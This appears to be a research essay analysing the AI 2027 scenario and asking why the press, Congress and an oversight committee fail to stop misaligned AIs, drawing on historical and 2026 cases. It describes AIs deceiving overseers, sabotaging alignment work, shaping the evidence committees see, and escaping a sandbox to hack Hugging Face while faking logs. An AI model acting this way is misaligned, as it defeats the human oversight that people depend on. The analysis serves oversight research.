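The wiretapping case is the most useful comparison, because the newspaper had the story and decided to wait. Thomas Tamm of the Justice Department first contacted the reporter Eric Lichtblau in the spring of 2004, according to HuffPost. By autumn Lichtblau and his colleague James Risen had a draft. The administration invited Philip Taubman, the paper's Washington bureau chief, to NSA headquarters, where officials told him about foiled plots and internal safeguards. Taubman and the executive editor, Bill Keller, concluded that publishing might cost American lives and held the story for more than a year. Lichtblau later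 told Greenway that he thought the administration had misled them.

The editors seem to have acted in good faith, but they had no independent way to judge the danger. One of the government's examples was a plan to bring down the Brooklyn Bridge with blowtorches, which the paper's publisher later found laughable. The Intercept (2015) reported that the NSA's assessment of the damage contained no specific example of an investigation the article had jeopardized. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA when the program began, had told Greenway that the harm was impossible to measure.

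The editors changed their minds because they learned more about how strongly some officials doubted that the program was legal, and because Risen was about to reveal the program in a book. Bush summoned the publisher and editors to the Oval Office for a last appeal, which failed. Then Lichtblau heard that the White House was considering asking a court to block publication, as the Nixon administration had done with the Pentagon Papers. The paper put the story on its website that evening, before the print edition came out.

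Nobody in AI 2027 asks the New York Times to delay its article, which seems unlikely for a story about a secret AI with bioweapons abilities during a race with China. The scenario is optimistic about the press here. If the White House had won a delay as long as the one for the wiretapping story in 2004, the public would first have heard about Agent-4 in late 2028, almost a year after people lost control. But a source who expects one newspaper to hesitate can choose another. WGBH (2014) reported that Snowden avoided the New York Times because it had held the wiretapping story. No single editor could have stopped his files from coming out.

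The remedies were slow and sometimes disappointing. Greenway points out that the 2008 law largely legalized what Risen and Lichtblau had exposed. The law also ordered the inspectors general of five agencies to conduct a full review of the program, which they finished in July 2009, three and a half years after the article (Inspectors General, 2009).

A reporter working on Agent-5 would have far less time, probably just November and December 2027. Ellsberg gave the New York Times thousands of pages, and the paper still needed about three months to prepare its first article. A reporter who received complete proof against Agent-5 on November 1 and worked at the same pace would publish in February 2028. The Oversight Committee shows that an administration can respond to a story within weeks when it wants to, so publication in November might still have helped. But only very strong evidence would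 have changed the mind of a President who had just refused a pause.

### Leaks about AI companies in 2026

People still take AI secrets to reporters. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic, a leading AI company, had been pitching to Congress. Politico cited three people who knew of the effort, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Four days after the leak, Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised lawmakers a partial rewrite. No historical remedy came nearly as fast, but a company gives up much less by rewriting a draft than by switching off its best model.

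Politico also obtained a draft of an AI executive order that President Trump had not signed, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Many people handle political documents like these. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a statement from Anthropic's head of federal affairs that the company had given its draft to a few congressional offices. The memo about Agent-4 had circulated only inside OpenBrain, so these leaks are fairly weak evidence about whether a similar memo would get out of a real company.

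Staff also speak up. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that a researcher resigning from Anthropic had jolted some lawmakers by warning that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. A warning like that can get attention without exposing any secret, but it conveys what AI researchers fear, and a second story about OpenBrain would have needed evidence of what one particular model was doing. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers a month later, which may make people with that kind of evidence more cautious.

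### From a front page to "total capture"

AI 2027 doesn't show how the race ending gets from media staff using Agent-5's software in December 2027 to the "total capture of government and media" by early 2030. It doesn't describe an owner selling a newspaper, an editor blocking a story, or a reporter discovering that an AI has altered their notes.

AI 2027 suggests only one mechanism, reporters' use of AI tools, and real newsrooms already use them. In February 2025, Semafor reported that the New York Times had approved several for its staff, including one that summarizes articles. The Times told its journalists not to use AI to draft or substantially revise articles, and not to give it confidential information from sources. Later that year, researchers led by Jenna Russell at the University of Maryland ran an AI-text detector on 186,000 articles from American newspapers. They estimated that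 AI had written at least part of about 9% of them, and found that newspapers rarely told readers.

Reporters at those newspapers can still use an AI company's software to transcribe an interview and then write a damning article about the company. The risk in AI 2027 is greater because the tools come from an AI that has something to hide. If reporters put their notes through software that Agent-5 had designed, Agent-5 might learn who their sources were. If they asked it to explain a technical document, it could give a needlessly confusing answer, as Agent-4 did to OpenBrain's researchers. A newspaper could protect itself by keeping sensitive work on older tools or on paper, but its editors would first have to suspect that they needed to.

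The press probably fails to expose Agent-5 more because of sincere trust than because of software. After OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028, even suspicious people often soften after long conversations with it, and journalists presumably would too. Their readers are also getting richer and healthier. Critics can still publish in 2029, when unhappy people are free to "post angry screeds into the void", so the media doesn't seem to be censored.

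It's easy to believe that the press misses Agent-5 in the two months when exposing it would have mattered most. The claim that the entire press is captured by 2030 is much harder to assess, because it covers thousands of competing outlets in many countries and AI 2027 gives almost no detail. A few outlets would probably have held out, but they would have been warning readers who had just lived through two of the best years in history.

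## Why does Congress not stop it?

In *AI 2027*, Congress issues subpoenas in October 2027, and many of its members want AI stopped. When Congress next appears, in December, its leaders are using Agent-5. The scenario doesn't describe what Congress does in between, so any account of that period has to start from what Congress can do and how many people have to agree to it.

Four of its powers could have mattered. The vote counts assume that every member votes.

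| Power | Who has to agree | How long it takes | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A committee, or often just its chair; contempt needs a majority of the chamber | Days to issue, sometimes years to enforce | The witness stays silent |
| Statute | 218 representatives, usually 60 senators, and the President; or 290 representatives and 67 senators without the President | Days if the votes exist, otherwise years | OpenBrain carries on |
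| Funding | The same people, but to keep the money flowing | Runs out on a fixed date | Federal money stops |
| Impeachment | 218 representatives to impeach and 67 senators to convict | One to five months for recent presidents | The official stays in office |

Funding is the only one of the four where doing nothing helps the people who want to stop.

### Getting witnesses to talk

Some of the people Congress subpoenas would be glad to testify. The safety team had lost the argument inside OpenBrain, and a subpoena gives worried employees a legal reason to speak, which a newspaper can't. Members of Congress don't need security clearances to hear secrets, so a committee could have heard the safety team's whole case behind closed doors by early November. It would have learned roughly what the Oversight Committee had learned before voting to continue. That might still have been useful, since AI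 2027 suggests that Congress matters more when the Oversight Committee is split. But Congress can't switch off a data center with a subpoena, which only produces information.

A member who heard something alarming in that room could also have made it public without anyone's agreement. In June 1971, while the Nixon administration was in court trying to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, Senator Mike Gravel read part of them aloud at a hearing of his subcommittee. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say as part of their legislative work, and the Supreme Court ruled the next year that this protection covered Gravel's reading.

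Administration officials are harder to question if the White House tells them not to appear. The committee and then the full chamber can vote to hold a witness in contempt, but prosecution is up to the Justice Department. The department answers to the President, who in this case supports OpenBrain. Congress can instead send its own officers to arrest the witness, but neither chamber has done so since the 1930s. Even if the department prosecutes, the witness may never testify. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, defied a House subpoena in October 2021. A jury convicted him nine months later, and he went to prison in 2024 without having answered the committee's questions.

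The remaining option is to sue, and the House tried this with Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed him on April 22, 2019, as part of its inquiry into whether Trump had obstructed justice. The White House told him not to testify, and the committee sued in August. In November, a federal judge ordered him to testify. An appeals panel then ruled that courts couldn't hear the case. The full appeals court reversed that ruling in August 2020, but three weeks later the panel dismissed the case for a different reason. McGahn answered questions on June 4, 2021, in private and within agreed limits. By then, more than 25 months had passed since the subpoena, and Trump had left office.

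If a subpoena issued in mid-October 2027 took as long, the witness would appear in late November 2029. By then, America has probably replaced Agent-5 with Consensus-1.

McGahn's case is close to the worst one for Congress, because he had been the President's lawyer. An OpenBrain executive could not claim the same immunity, and most companies negotiate long before anyone mentions arrest. Still, the White House could argue that much of what the executive knows is classified and belongs to the government. That dispute would only need to last ten weeks, rather than the two years McGahn's took.

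### When the CIA searched its investigators' computers

Congress can also depend on the agency it is investigating even when it gets the documents it wants. In 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee began studying how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects after the September 11, 2001 attacks. The CIA insisted that the committee's staff read its files in a building the agency had leased, on computers it had supplied, but agreed to keep the staff's part of the network separate from its own.

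The committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, described what followed in a Senate speech on March 11, 2014. Twice in 2010, the CIA removed documents that her staff could already see, about 920 in all. The staff later found drafts of an internal CIA review that agreed with some of their harshest findings, which the agency was officially disputing. CIA employees then searched the staff's side of the network to find out how the staff had got the drafts. The agency also asked the Justice Department to consider whether the staff had committed a crime.

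The CIA's director, John Brennan, publicly denied that the agency had hacked into the Senate's computers. But in July 2014 the CIA's own inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files, and that the accusation against the staff was based on inaccurate information. Brennan apologized. A review board later recommended against disciplining any of the five.

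The study survived, partly because people inside the CIA told the truth, and the committee published a 500-page summary that December. Brennan himself had told Feinstein about the search in January, and the agency's own inspector general confirmed it. Agent-5 would not need a search to learn a committee chair's plans, because the chair would be asking it for advice. In AI 2027, the copies of Agent-5 that handle classified material run on separate, extra-secure machines and are trained to keep secrets. But within a few months the whole collective knows everything important going on in the government, and there is no one like Brennan or the inspector general to tell the chair.

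### The votes to stop it by law

To make OpenBrain shut down Agent-4, Congress would have to pass a law, and the President would presumably veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators, so either 146 representatives or 34 senators could block an override. Congress has overridden only about 7% of vetoes on bills that presidents returned to it.

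Suppose that 70 senators wanted to stop AI in October, an extraordinary number in a divided country. Agent-5 would have to change only four minds to prevent the Senate from overriding a veto. If 60 senators wanted to stop AI, it wouldn't have to change any. Even if the President agreed to stop AI, 41 senators could block an ordinary bill by refusing to end debate.

Congress can move fast when it has the votes. Trump vetoed the annual defense bill on December 23, 2020, and both chambers had overridden him by January 1. That bill already had huge majorities, and Congress had passed one like it every year for decades. A bill that the leadership dislikes takes longer. In September 2025, Representatives Thomas Massie, a Republican, and Ro Khanna, a Democrat, started a petition to force a House vote on releasing the government's files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Speaker and the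 President both opposed it. The petition got the required 218 signatures in November, the President dropped his opposition, and the bill became law eleven weeks after the petition began.

Eleven weeks from mid-October 2027 is the end of December, when the humans in the scenario lose their last plausible chance to stop Agent-5. A determined majority could perhaps have saved time by attaching a ban to the next defense bill, which Congress usually finishes in December. The President could have vetoed that bill too, but he would also have rejected its provisions on soldiers' pay. AI 2027 doesn't mention anyone trying this approach.

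### Would cutting off the money work?

Federal agencies can spend only what Congress has given them, and most of that money has to be renewed every year by October 1. Congress rarely finishes on time, and usually passes a stopgap that runs out in November or December. In 2027, that would be just when opponents of Agent-5 needed leverage. A majority of either chamber, or 41 senators, could stop the money just by withholding their votes.

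OpenBrain doesn't depend on federal money. AI 2027 puts its revenue at $35 billion in 2026 and the annual cost of its computing power at $40 billion, and investors are eager to cover the difference. The scenario gives no figure for its Defense Department contract, but losing it would be an inconvenience and wouldn't shut down the data centers. The Pentagon can also generally spend its research money over two years, so the contract might continue even after Congress missed its first funding deadline.

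Cutting off the contract could even backfire. The Oversight Committee exists under that contract, so Congress might abolish the committee by ending it.

Spending bills would give Congress more control over who uses the AI, and Agent-5 gains most of its power through the government. Congress often uses these bills to bar agencies from spending money on a particular purpose. Such a ban on Agent-5 could have kept the Pentagon and Cabinet officials from using it without restricting OpenBrain's own business. The President would have had to accept the ban or let parts of the government shut down. He might well have chosen the shutdown, because he thought he was winning a race with China. AI companies kept working throughout the 43-day shutdown in autumn 2025.

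### Impeachment

Congress can impeach the President, the Vice President and other federal officials, but not the head of a private company or an AI. Conviction takes two-thirds of the Senate, so the 34 senators who could sustain a veto could also block a conviction. In February 2021, a month after a mob attacked the Capitol with senators inside, 57 senators voted to convict Trump, ten short of the number needed.

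Turning down a treaty with China is a much weaker case for impeachment than that. Many senators would call it a bad decision but not an impeachable one. Removing the President would also hand the office to the Vice President, who would probably hear the same arguments from the same advisers.

### What could have happened between October and December

The most likely explanation is ordinary delay, which requires no interference from an AI. The committees send their subpoenas, and lawyers for OpenBrain and the White House start negotiating over which documents are classified. A few members of the safety team testify in private. The White House points to its new Oversight Committee, which gives anyone who is unsure a respectable reason to wait. Members go home for Thanksgiving. Someone drafts a bill, and several committees argue over which of them should consider it first.

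Access to Agent-5 is expensive and restricted, and AI 2027 gives it to the most powerful members of Congress, who also control what Congress does next. The chairs of the 20 House and 16 Senate standing committees, together with the Speaker and the Senate majority leader, are 38 of the 535 members. They decide which hearings take place and which bills come to a vote. If most of them lose interest in stopping Agent-5, the other members will struggle to do much beyond making speeches.

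Agent-5 could keep Congress from stopping it without having to argue that AI is safe. For example, it could help a committee chair with a farm bill that had been stuck for years, and mention that a colleague would support the bill if the chair dropped a hearing. AI 2027 has Agent-5 trading favors in about this way, and to outsiders Congress would seem to be working unusually well.

The silence of the other 500 members is harder to believe. An ambitious backbencher without access to Agent-5 would have good reason to keep raising the alarm. Some probably do, and the critics whom the public dismisses in December could easily include members of Congress. They would have a platform and legal immunity, but no better evidence than the other critics. Congress acts by majority, so a few stubborn members can keep repeating a warning but can't act on it.

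### The break-in at Hugging Face

A break-in by two OpenAI models in July 2026 gave Congress some practice with AI incidents. OpenAI was testing the models on cybersecurity tasks, with their usual guardrails lowered, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models found a previously unknown security hole and used it to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, which might have held the answers to the test. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose AI was responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that it was theirs.

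On August 10, Rep. Greg Casar (2026) and 28 other House Democrats asked OpenAI to publish the logs of what the agents had done. They also sent 23 questions and wanted answers within two weeks. One question was whether any model had left notes or code to help later models escape the company's control.

OpenAI replied on August 31, a week late and without the logs. Two days later, Casar (2026) responded that the company had mostly pointed to material it or others had already made public, including METR's report. That material had made the incident look much worse. Roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on a message board they improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Some had faked records or tried to alter the logs, and none had alerted a human. OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and again on July 5, but the tests continued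 both times.

Casar also objected that the outside investigators had only six days of supervised access and could look only at the period from June 26 to July 13. The agents had first got past OpenAI's internet barrier on May 26, a month before that period began. He said the company still hadn't disclosed how often its models had gone online without permission, or whether it had told any government agency about the break-in.

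That is a critic's summary of OpenAI's answer. The company told the Associated Press that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report (*Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, ABC News, 2026). It may also have had good reasons to keep the raw logs private, since other attackers could use a full record of a successful attack to repeat it. But a committee with a subpoena could have read the logs in confidence.

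Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, explained that the Democrats, as the minority party, couldn't call a hearing or compel a witness, and that Speaker Mike Johnson and the Republican committee chairs controlled scheduling. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) therefore asked Johnson for immediate public hearings where the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. Johnson had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in June and called the meeting very good and productive.

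Anthropic had a similar problem and responded similarly. It had disclosed three incidents in which its models left a test environment and hacked another organization, after taking months to notice them. Rep. Greg Casar asked how often this had happened over the past year with models in use inside the company. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), his office complained that Anthropic did not answer that question and also withheld its logs. OpenBrain used Agent-4 only internally, so this is the kind of question Congress would most need answered in October 2027.

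Some Republicans were just as interested. On August 3 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI. Hawley sent 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after the company detected the behavior, according to Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties. Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton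 among the speakers.

Senator Hawley held a public hearing on September 30. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that Hawley told the room Altman had declined an invitation to testify. A witness can decline an invitation without penalty. The senators also disagreed about whether slowing down would hand the lead to China. In AI 2027's race ending, the people who argue that it would win every important vote.

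The hearing came 71 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. At that speed, Congress would have held its first big hearing on a mid-October 2027 leak on December 25. The comparison is a bit unfair, because Congress takes most of August off and the leak about Agent-4 was more frightening. However, unlike in the scenario, no AI was advising the chairman in 2026.

### What Kokotajlo asked the Senate to do

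One of Hawley's witnesses was Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, gave about a 50% chance that AI companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028. He told the senators that people in such a company would rely on the AIs to explain what is going on. He also warned that misaligned AIs that are very good at hacking might cover up evidence of their own misbehavior.

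He recommended that the companies be far more open, and compared METR, with its limited access, to an investigator who visits Jurassic Park after a worker's death but may not ask about the other dinosaurs that got out. He also recommended that the government move computing power away from automating AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, by recent estimates, and he suggested reducing that share to something like 10%.

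Congress could get some of that openness through committee subpoenas, but limiting computing power would require a law. Cutting research's share of computing from 50% to 10% would leave the companies with a fifth of the research computing they have now, so they would presumably fight it hard. Compliance would be relatively easy to check, because he expects progress toward automated research to slow visibly if the companies obey the limit.

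### Two bills

Two days after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario". Rozen (2026) reported in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that the bill defines such a scenario as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend.

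The break-in at Hugging Face fits that definition well. Agent-4's quiet sabotage of alignment research might fit it too, but OpenBrain would say that nobody had proved it. The larger difficulty is who would decide on a shutdown. OpenBrain and the government had already agreed on an emergency shutdown system in August 2027, so in October they mainly lacked the will to use it. The bill would give the decision to a department that answers to the President. The department's secretary, as a Cabinet member, would be talking to Agent-5 by December.

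The second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is much more drastic. It would ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, ABC News reported. Sanders announced it in September with Casar as the House sponsor, and it hadn't become law by early December.

Under the ban, doing nothing would no longer favor the companies. If the regulator never wrote its rules, the pause would continue. Repealing the law would take another law, so the blocking minorities that protect OpenBrain in the race ending would protect the pause instead. Agent-5 would need 218 representatives, 60 senators and a President to repeal the ban, whereas a President and 34 senators would be enough to prevent it from passing. Agent-5 might find it easier to persuade the regulator to write weak rules.

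A law would help only if Congress passed it before the crisis, while the President was willing to sign it or two-thirds of each chamber would vote to override a veto. But ABC News pointed out that even narrow attempts to regulate the technology industry have failed over the years, and that Congress did little with the 2024 recommendations of a bipartisan Senate working group on AI. Meanwhile, California sued OpenAI over the break-in in November.

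### The Congress that would have to act

The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Balance of power latest*). The new Congress sits from January 2027 to January 2029, which covers the whole period in which people in the scenario could still have stopped Agent-5.

This makes the October subpoenas more realistic than they may have looked when AI 2027 came out. A minority party can't issue subpoenas, and in the scenario the opposition is the party keenest to stop AI. In 2027 that party will have the committee chairs, so members who could only write letters in 2026 will be able to demand the logs. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late October 2026 twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on a model until independent oversight existed.

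It also makes the silence after October harder to explain. Chairs from the opposition party would have had nine months to prepare and little reason to believe the White House's claim that everything was now under control. They would still need many Republicans to override a veto. The examples of Hawley and Moran suggest that some would join them, though probably not enough.

Congressional offices have started using AI themselves. In September 2025 Axios reported that the House would offer Microsoft's Copilot assistant to up to 6,000 staff members for a year. The House had banned Copilot 18 months earlier over fears that it would leak House data. Copilot ran mostly on OpenAI's models at the time, so staff could have used OpenAI's technology to help draft letters to the company.

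Summarizing documents with Copilot is very different from confiding in Agent-5 for hours every day, and staff can still do the work without it. Relying on AI becomes a problem when people can't read the evidence unaided. The logs that Casar wanted cover about 1,200 agents. METR's investigators used AI to help analyze their material, and warned that they couldn't rule out errors as a result. A committee that obtained the logs of 300,000 copies of Agent-4 would need far more help. If OpenBrain provided that help, the committee would be in much the same position as the Senate staff who read the CIA's files on the CIA's computers.

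## Why does the Oversight Committee let Agent-4 and Agent-5 continue?

Unlike Congress, the Oversight Committee can hear from the safety team without a subpoena and stop Agent-4 without a new law. Its ten members need only a single vote, which they hold in October 2027, while humans can still switch the AI off.

### The committee and its choice

The White House creates the committee by expanding its existing contract with OpenBrain. It is a joint management committee of company leaders and several government employees, but *AI 2027* doesn't specify how the ten seats are divided. OpenBrain's leaders may have a majority, or they may need votes from a few officials to form one.

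OpenBrain's committee both runs the company and oversees it, so its members have to judge decisions they helped make. A bank, by contrast, is checked by examiners who don't manage it. One of the government's worries in October is that a private company is becoming too powerful, and seats on the committee give officials a share of that power. If the committee stopped Agent-4, the officials would lose some of that power and the executives would lose their best AI.

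The safety researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that Agent-4 may be misaligned, and that the whole project now depends on it. They warn that there is a serious chance of an AI takeover if OpenBrain keeps trusting Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive. They say a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and both options seem extreme and unlikely.

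OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring while the company continues at almost full speed. This suits undecided committee members, because they can take the warning seriously and still vote to continue. But the compromise probably keeps nearly all the risk. The safety team's experiments had suggested that more training might not fix a misaligned AI, and better monitoring would still rely on AIs much less capable than Agent-4.

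One argument for continuing is that a treaty with China seems unlikely. China offers such a treaty within weeks, but the committee apparently never reconsiders its vote.

### Two changed votes

The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, to continue in one and to slow down in the other, so two switched votes separate them. AI 2027 attributes the slowdown to public pressure and fear of misalignment, but both are also present before the vote in the race ending. The difference must lie in how a couple of members weigh them, which the story doesn't explain. The authors thought the race ending was more plausible, but the narrow margin suggests they didn't consider the committee's failure inevitable.

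Agent-4 was already running, so a 5–5 tie would presumably have left it running. In the race ending, two of its supporters would therefore have had to switch sides to stop it.

Agent-4 leaves a close vote to chance, which is a little odd because it runs the company's cybersecurity and could probably find out which members were wavering. Perhaps it is much better at AI research than at office politics, or fears that lobbying would expose it. If Agent-4 could have swayed two members, the slowdown ending is less plausible and the race ending more so.

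Committee members can vote to slow down without deciding whether Agent-4 is guilty. OpenBrain keeps it running at first but locks the shared memory, so its copies have to write to one another in English on Slack. The copies have already told many lies, and each now has to invent new ones to maintain the old ones. The safety team uses weaker AIs, which are fast enough to read every message, to hunt for these lies, and trains a lie detector on the lies it finds. By using the detector and questioning isolated copies, the team learns that Agent-4 has been hiding that it has mostly worked out how to read an AI's internal workings.

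The people who wanted to continue were right that replacing Agent-4 would lose OpenBrain its lead. Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70-fold, but its more transparent replacement manages only 20-fold, and by December DeepCent has caught up. To protect OpenBrain's position, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AI projects of five American rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The rivals' leaders get seats on the committee, and they are better overseers because they trust OpenBrain's safety record much less than OpenBrain does.

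AI 2027 optimistically assumes that OpenBrain could simply shut Agent-4 down once it knew the AI was misaligned. AI Futures Project revisited this assumption in its later scenario about competing AIs.

### The second failure

In the race ending, OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November "after some debate", but AI 2027 doesn't mention a vote by the committee. This was the obvious time to hold one, because four of the ten members had wanted to stop Agent-4, which had now designed something far more capable than itself.

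From then on, the committee sees only the evidence Agent-5 wants it to see. Agent-5 can learn from the company's Slack messages and emails, which probably show who is worried and what would reassure them. Teams of its copies quickly build polished demonstrations of what it could do with more autonomy, such as running power plants more efficiently, developing profitable products, helping with military research and carrying out untraceable cyberattacks on China. The committee is jubilant and gives it more autonomy in all these areas. Members may feel they are being cautious because they leave the monitoring system in place, but Agent-5 designed much of that system.

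The members are also judging their own record. To reverse course, those who voted to continue would have to admit that they had let a dangerous AI build its successor, after the White House had told the public that OpenBrain was under control. Nothing has visibly gone wrong, either. AI 2027 considers them fairly easy to persuade for these reasons, and an ordinary executive with a good presentation might have done it. The story leaves out what happened to the four dissenters. They needed to win over only two colleagues, but all the evidence they could show them in November came from the same source.

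### How shaped evidence defeats a majority

A simple model shows how much damage this can do. Suppose stopping Agent-5 is the right decision and nine members vote on it, an odd number so they can't tie. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and they decide independently. The majority is then right about 73% of the time, more often than any single member, because the members who are right usually outvote those who are wrong. The French mathematician Condorcet published this result in 1785.

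Majority voting makes the committee less reliable than its members once each member is more likely to be wrong than right. If evidence shaped by Agent-5 lowers each member's chance of being right to 40%, the majority is right only about 27% of the time. Agent-5 would then have made each member 20 percentage points less reliable and the committee 47 points less reliable. Adding members would make the majority even less likely to be right.

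If all nine members rely on one report that is right 60% of the time, the committee will also be right 60% of the time, no better than a single member who follows the report. In November Agent-5 shapes the report, which favors more autonomy whether or not that is safe. A committee that follows it will therefore be wrong whenever the right decision is to stop.

Agent-5 doesn't need to influence every Committee member. In the table, some members follow its report, and each of the others judges independently, with a 60% chance of being right.

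| Members who follow Agent-5's report | Chance that the majority votes to stop |
|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | 73% |
| 1 | 59% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 5 or more | 0% |

If two of the nine members follow the report, the committee is more likely to be wrong than right. Once four do, the committee can decide correctly only if all five of the others are right.

Real committee members are never fully independent. Even in October, all ten hear the same presentations, and the officials among them answer to the same President. But in October they hear two sides, one of which is trying to stop the AI. By November, the committee badly needs a source of information that neither Agent-5 nor OpenBrain's managers control.

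### Who could hold back a model in 2026?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee became an independent body reporting to the company's board in 2024. The Decoder reported that Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, would chair it. The other members were Quora's chief executive, a retired general and a former top lawyer at Sony. The members have careers outside OpenAI, so they have less at stake in any one model than OpenBrain's leaders do. Together with the full board, they can delay a release until the company deals with their concerns.

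The weak point of oversight committees is that they depend on senior managers to brief them on the safety of major models. Those briefings can be wrong even if the managers don't lie. OpenBrain's leaders sincerely believed that their quick fixes had worked, and they would have told such a committee so.

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reported that the company had confirmed it was withholding the model for safety reasons (*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model reportedly tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Unlike OpenBrain's leaders, who wanted proof, OpenAI seems to have acted on bad test results alone.

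OpenAI's decision was easier because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it already had a strong new model to sell. It was also deciding whether to release a model to the public, and a company can withhold a model from sale while still using it for research. Agent-4 does all its damage inside OpenBrain, so a power to delay releases would not have prevented it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

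Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's, might close this gap. Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model could sabotage its successor while the company is still using it internally. In AI 2027, Agent-4 sabotages Agent-5 during internal use.

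In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that they had Anthropic equipment and office space. They have roughly as much access as Anthropic's own risk team. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR publishes its own assessments and the company can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data, and METR can tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified. The company's other evaluators get less access and weaker publishing rights.

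In METR's first big report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators shared their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative to keep rivals from using it to speed up their own work. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Without that evidence, readers can't check how METR chose between them.

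The Oversight Committee wouldn't have this problem, because its members could read the full report in private. In October 2027, such a report would have given them a third view, from people who had neither written the memo nor run the company. In the slowdown ending, outside researchers provide that view only after the vote.

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff for the job and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research center that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an auditor with such ties might have to step aside. Gyges also thought the plan looked like an attempt to evade oversight, but METR's November report is some evidence against that, because it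 alarmed many people in the field and some called for new regulation.

The criticism about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and can't order the company to stop anything.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" there too. Two months later the company named four assessors, each with a different task. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls this a pilot.

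- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own tests catch problems such as deception.
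- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

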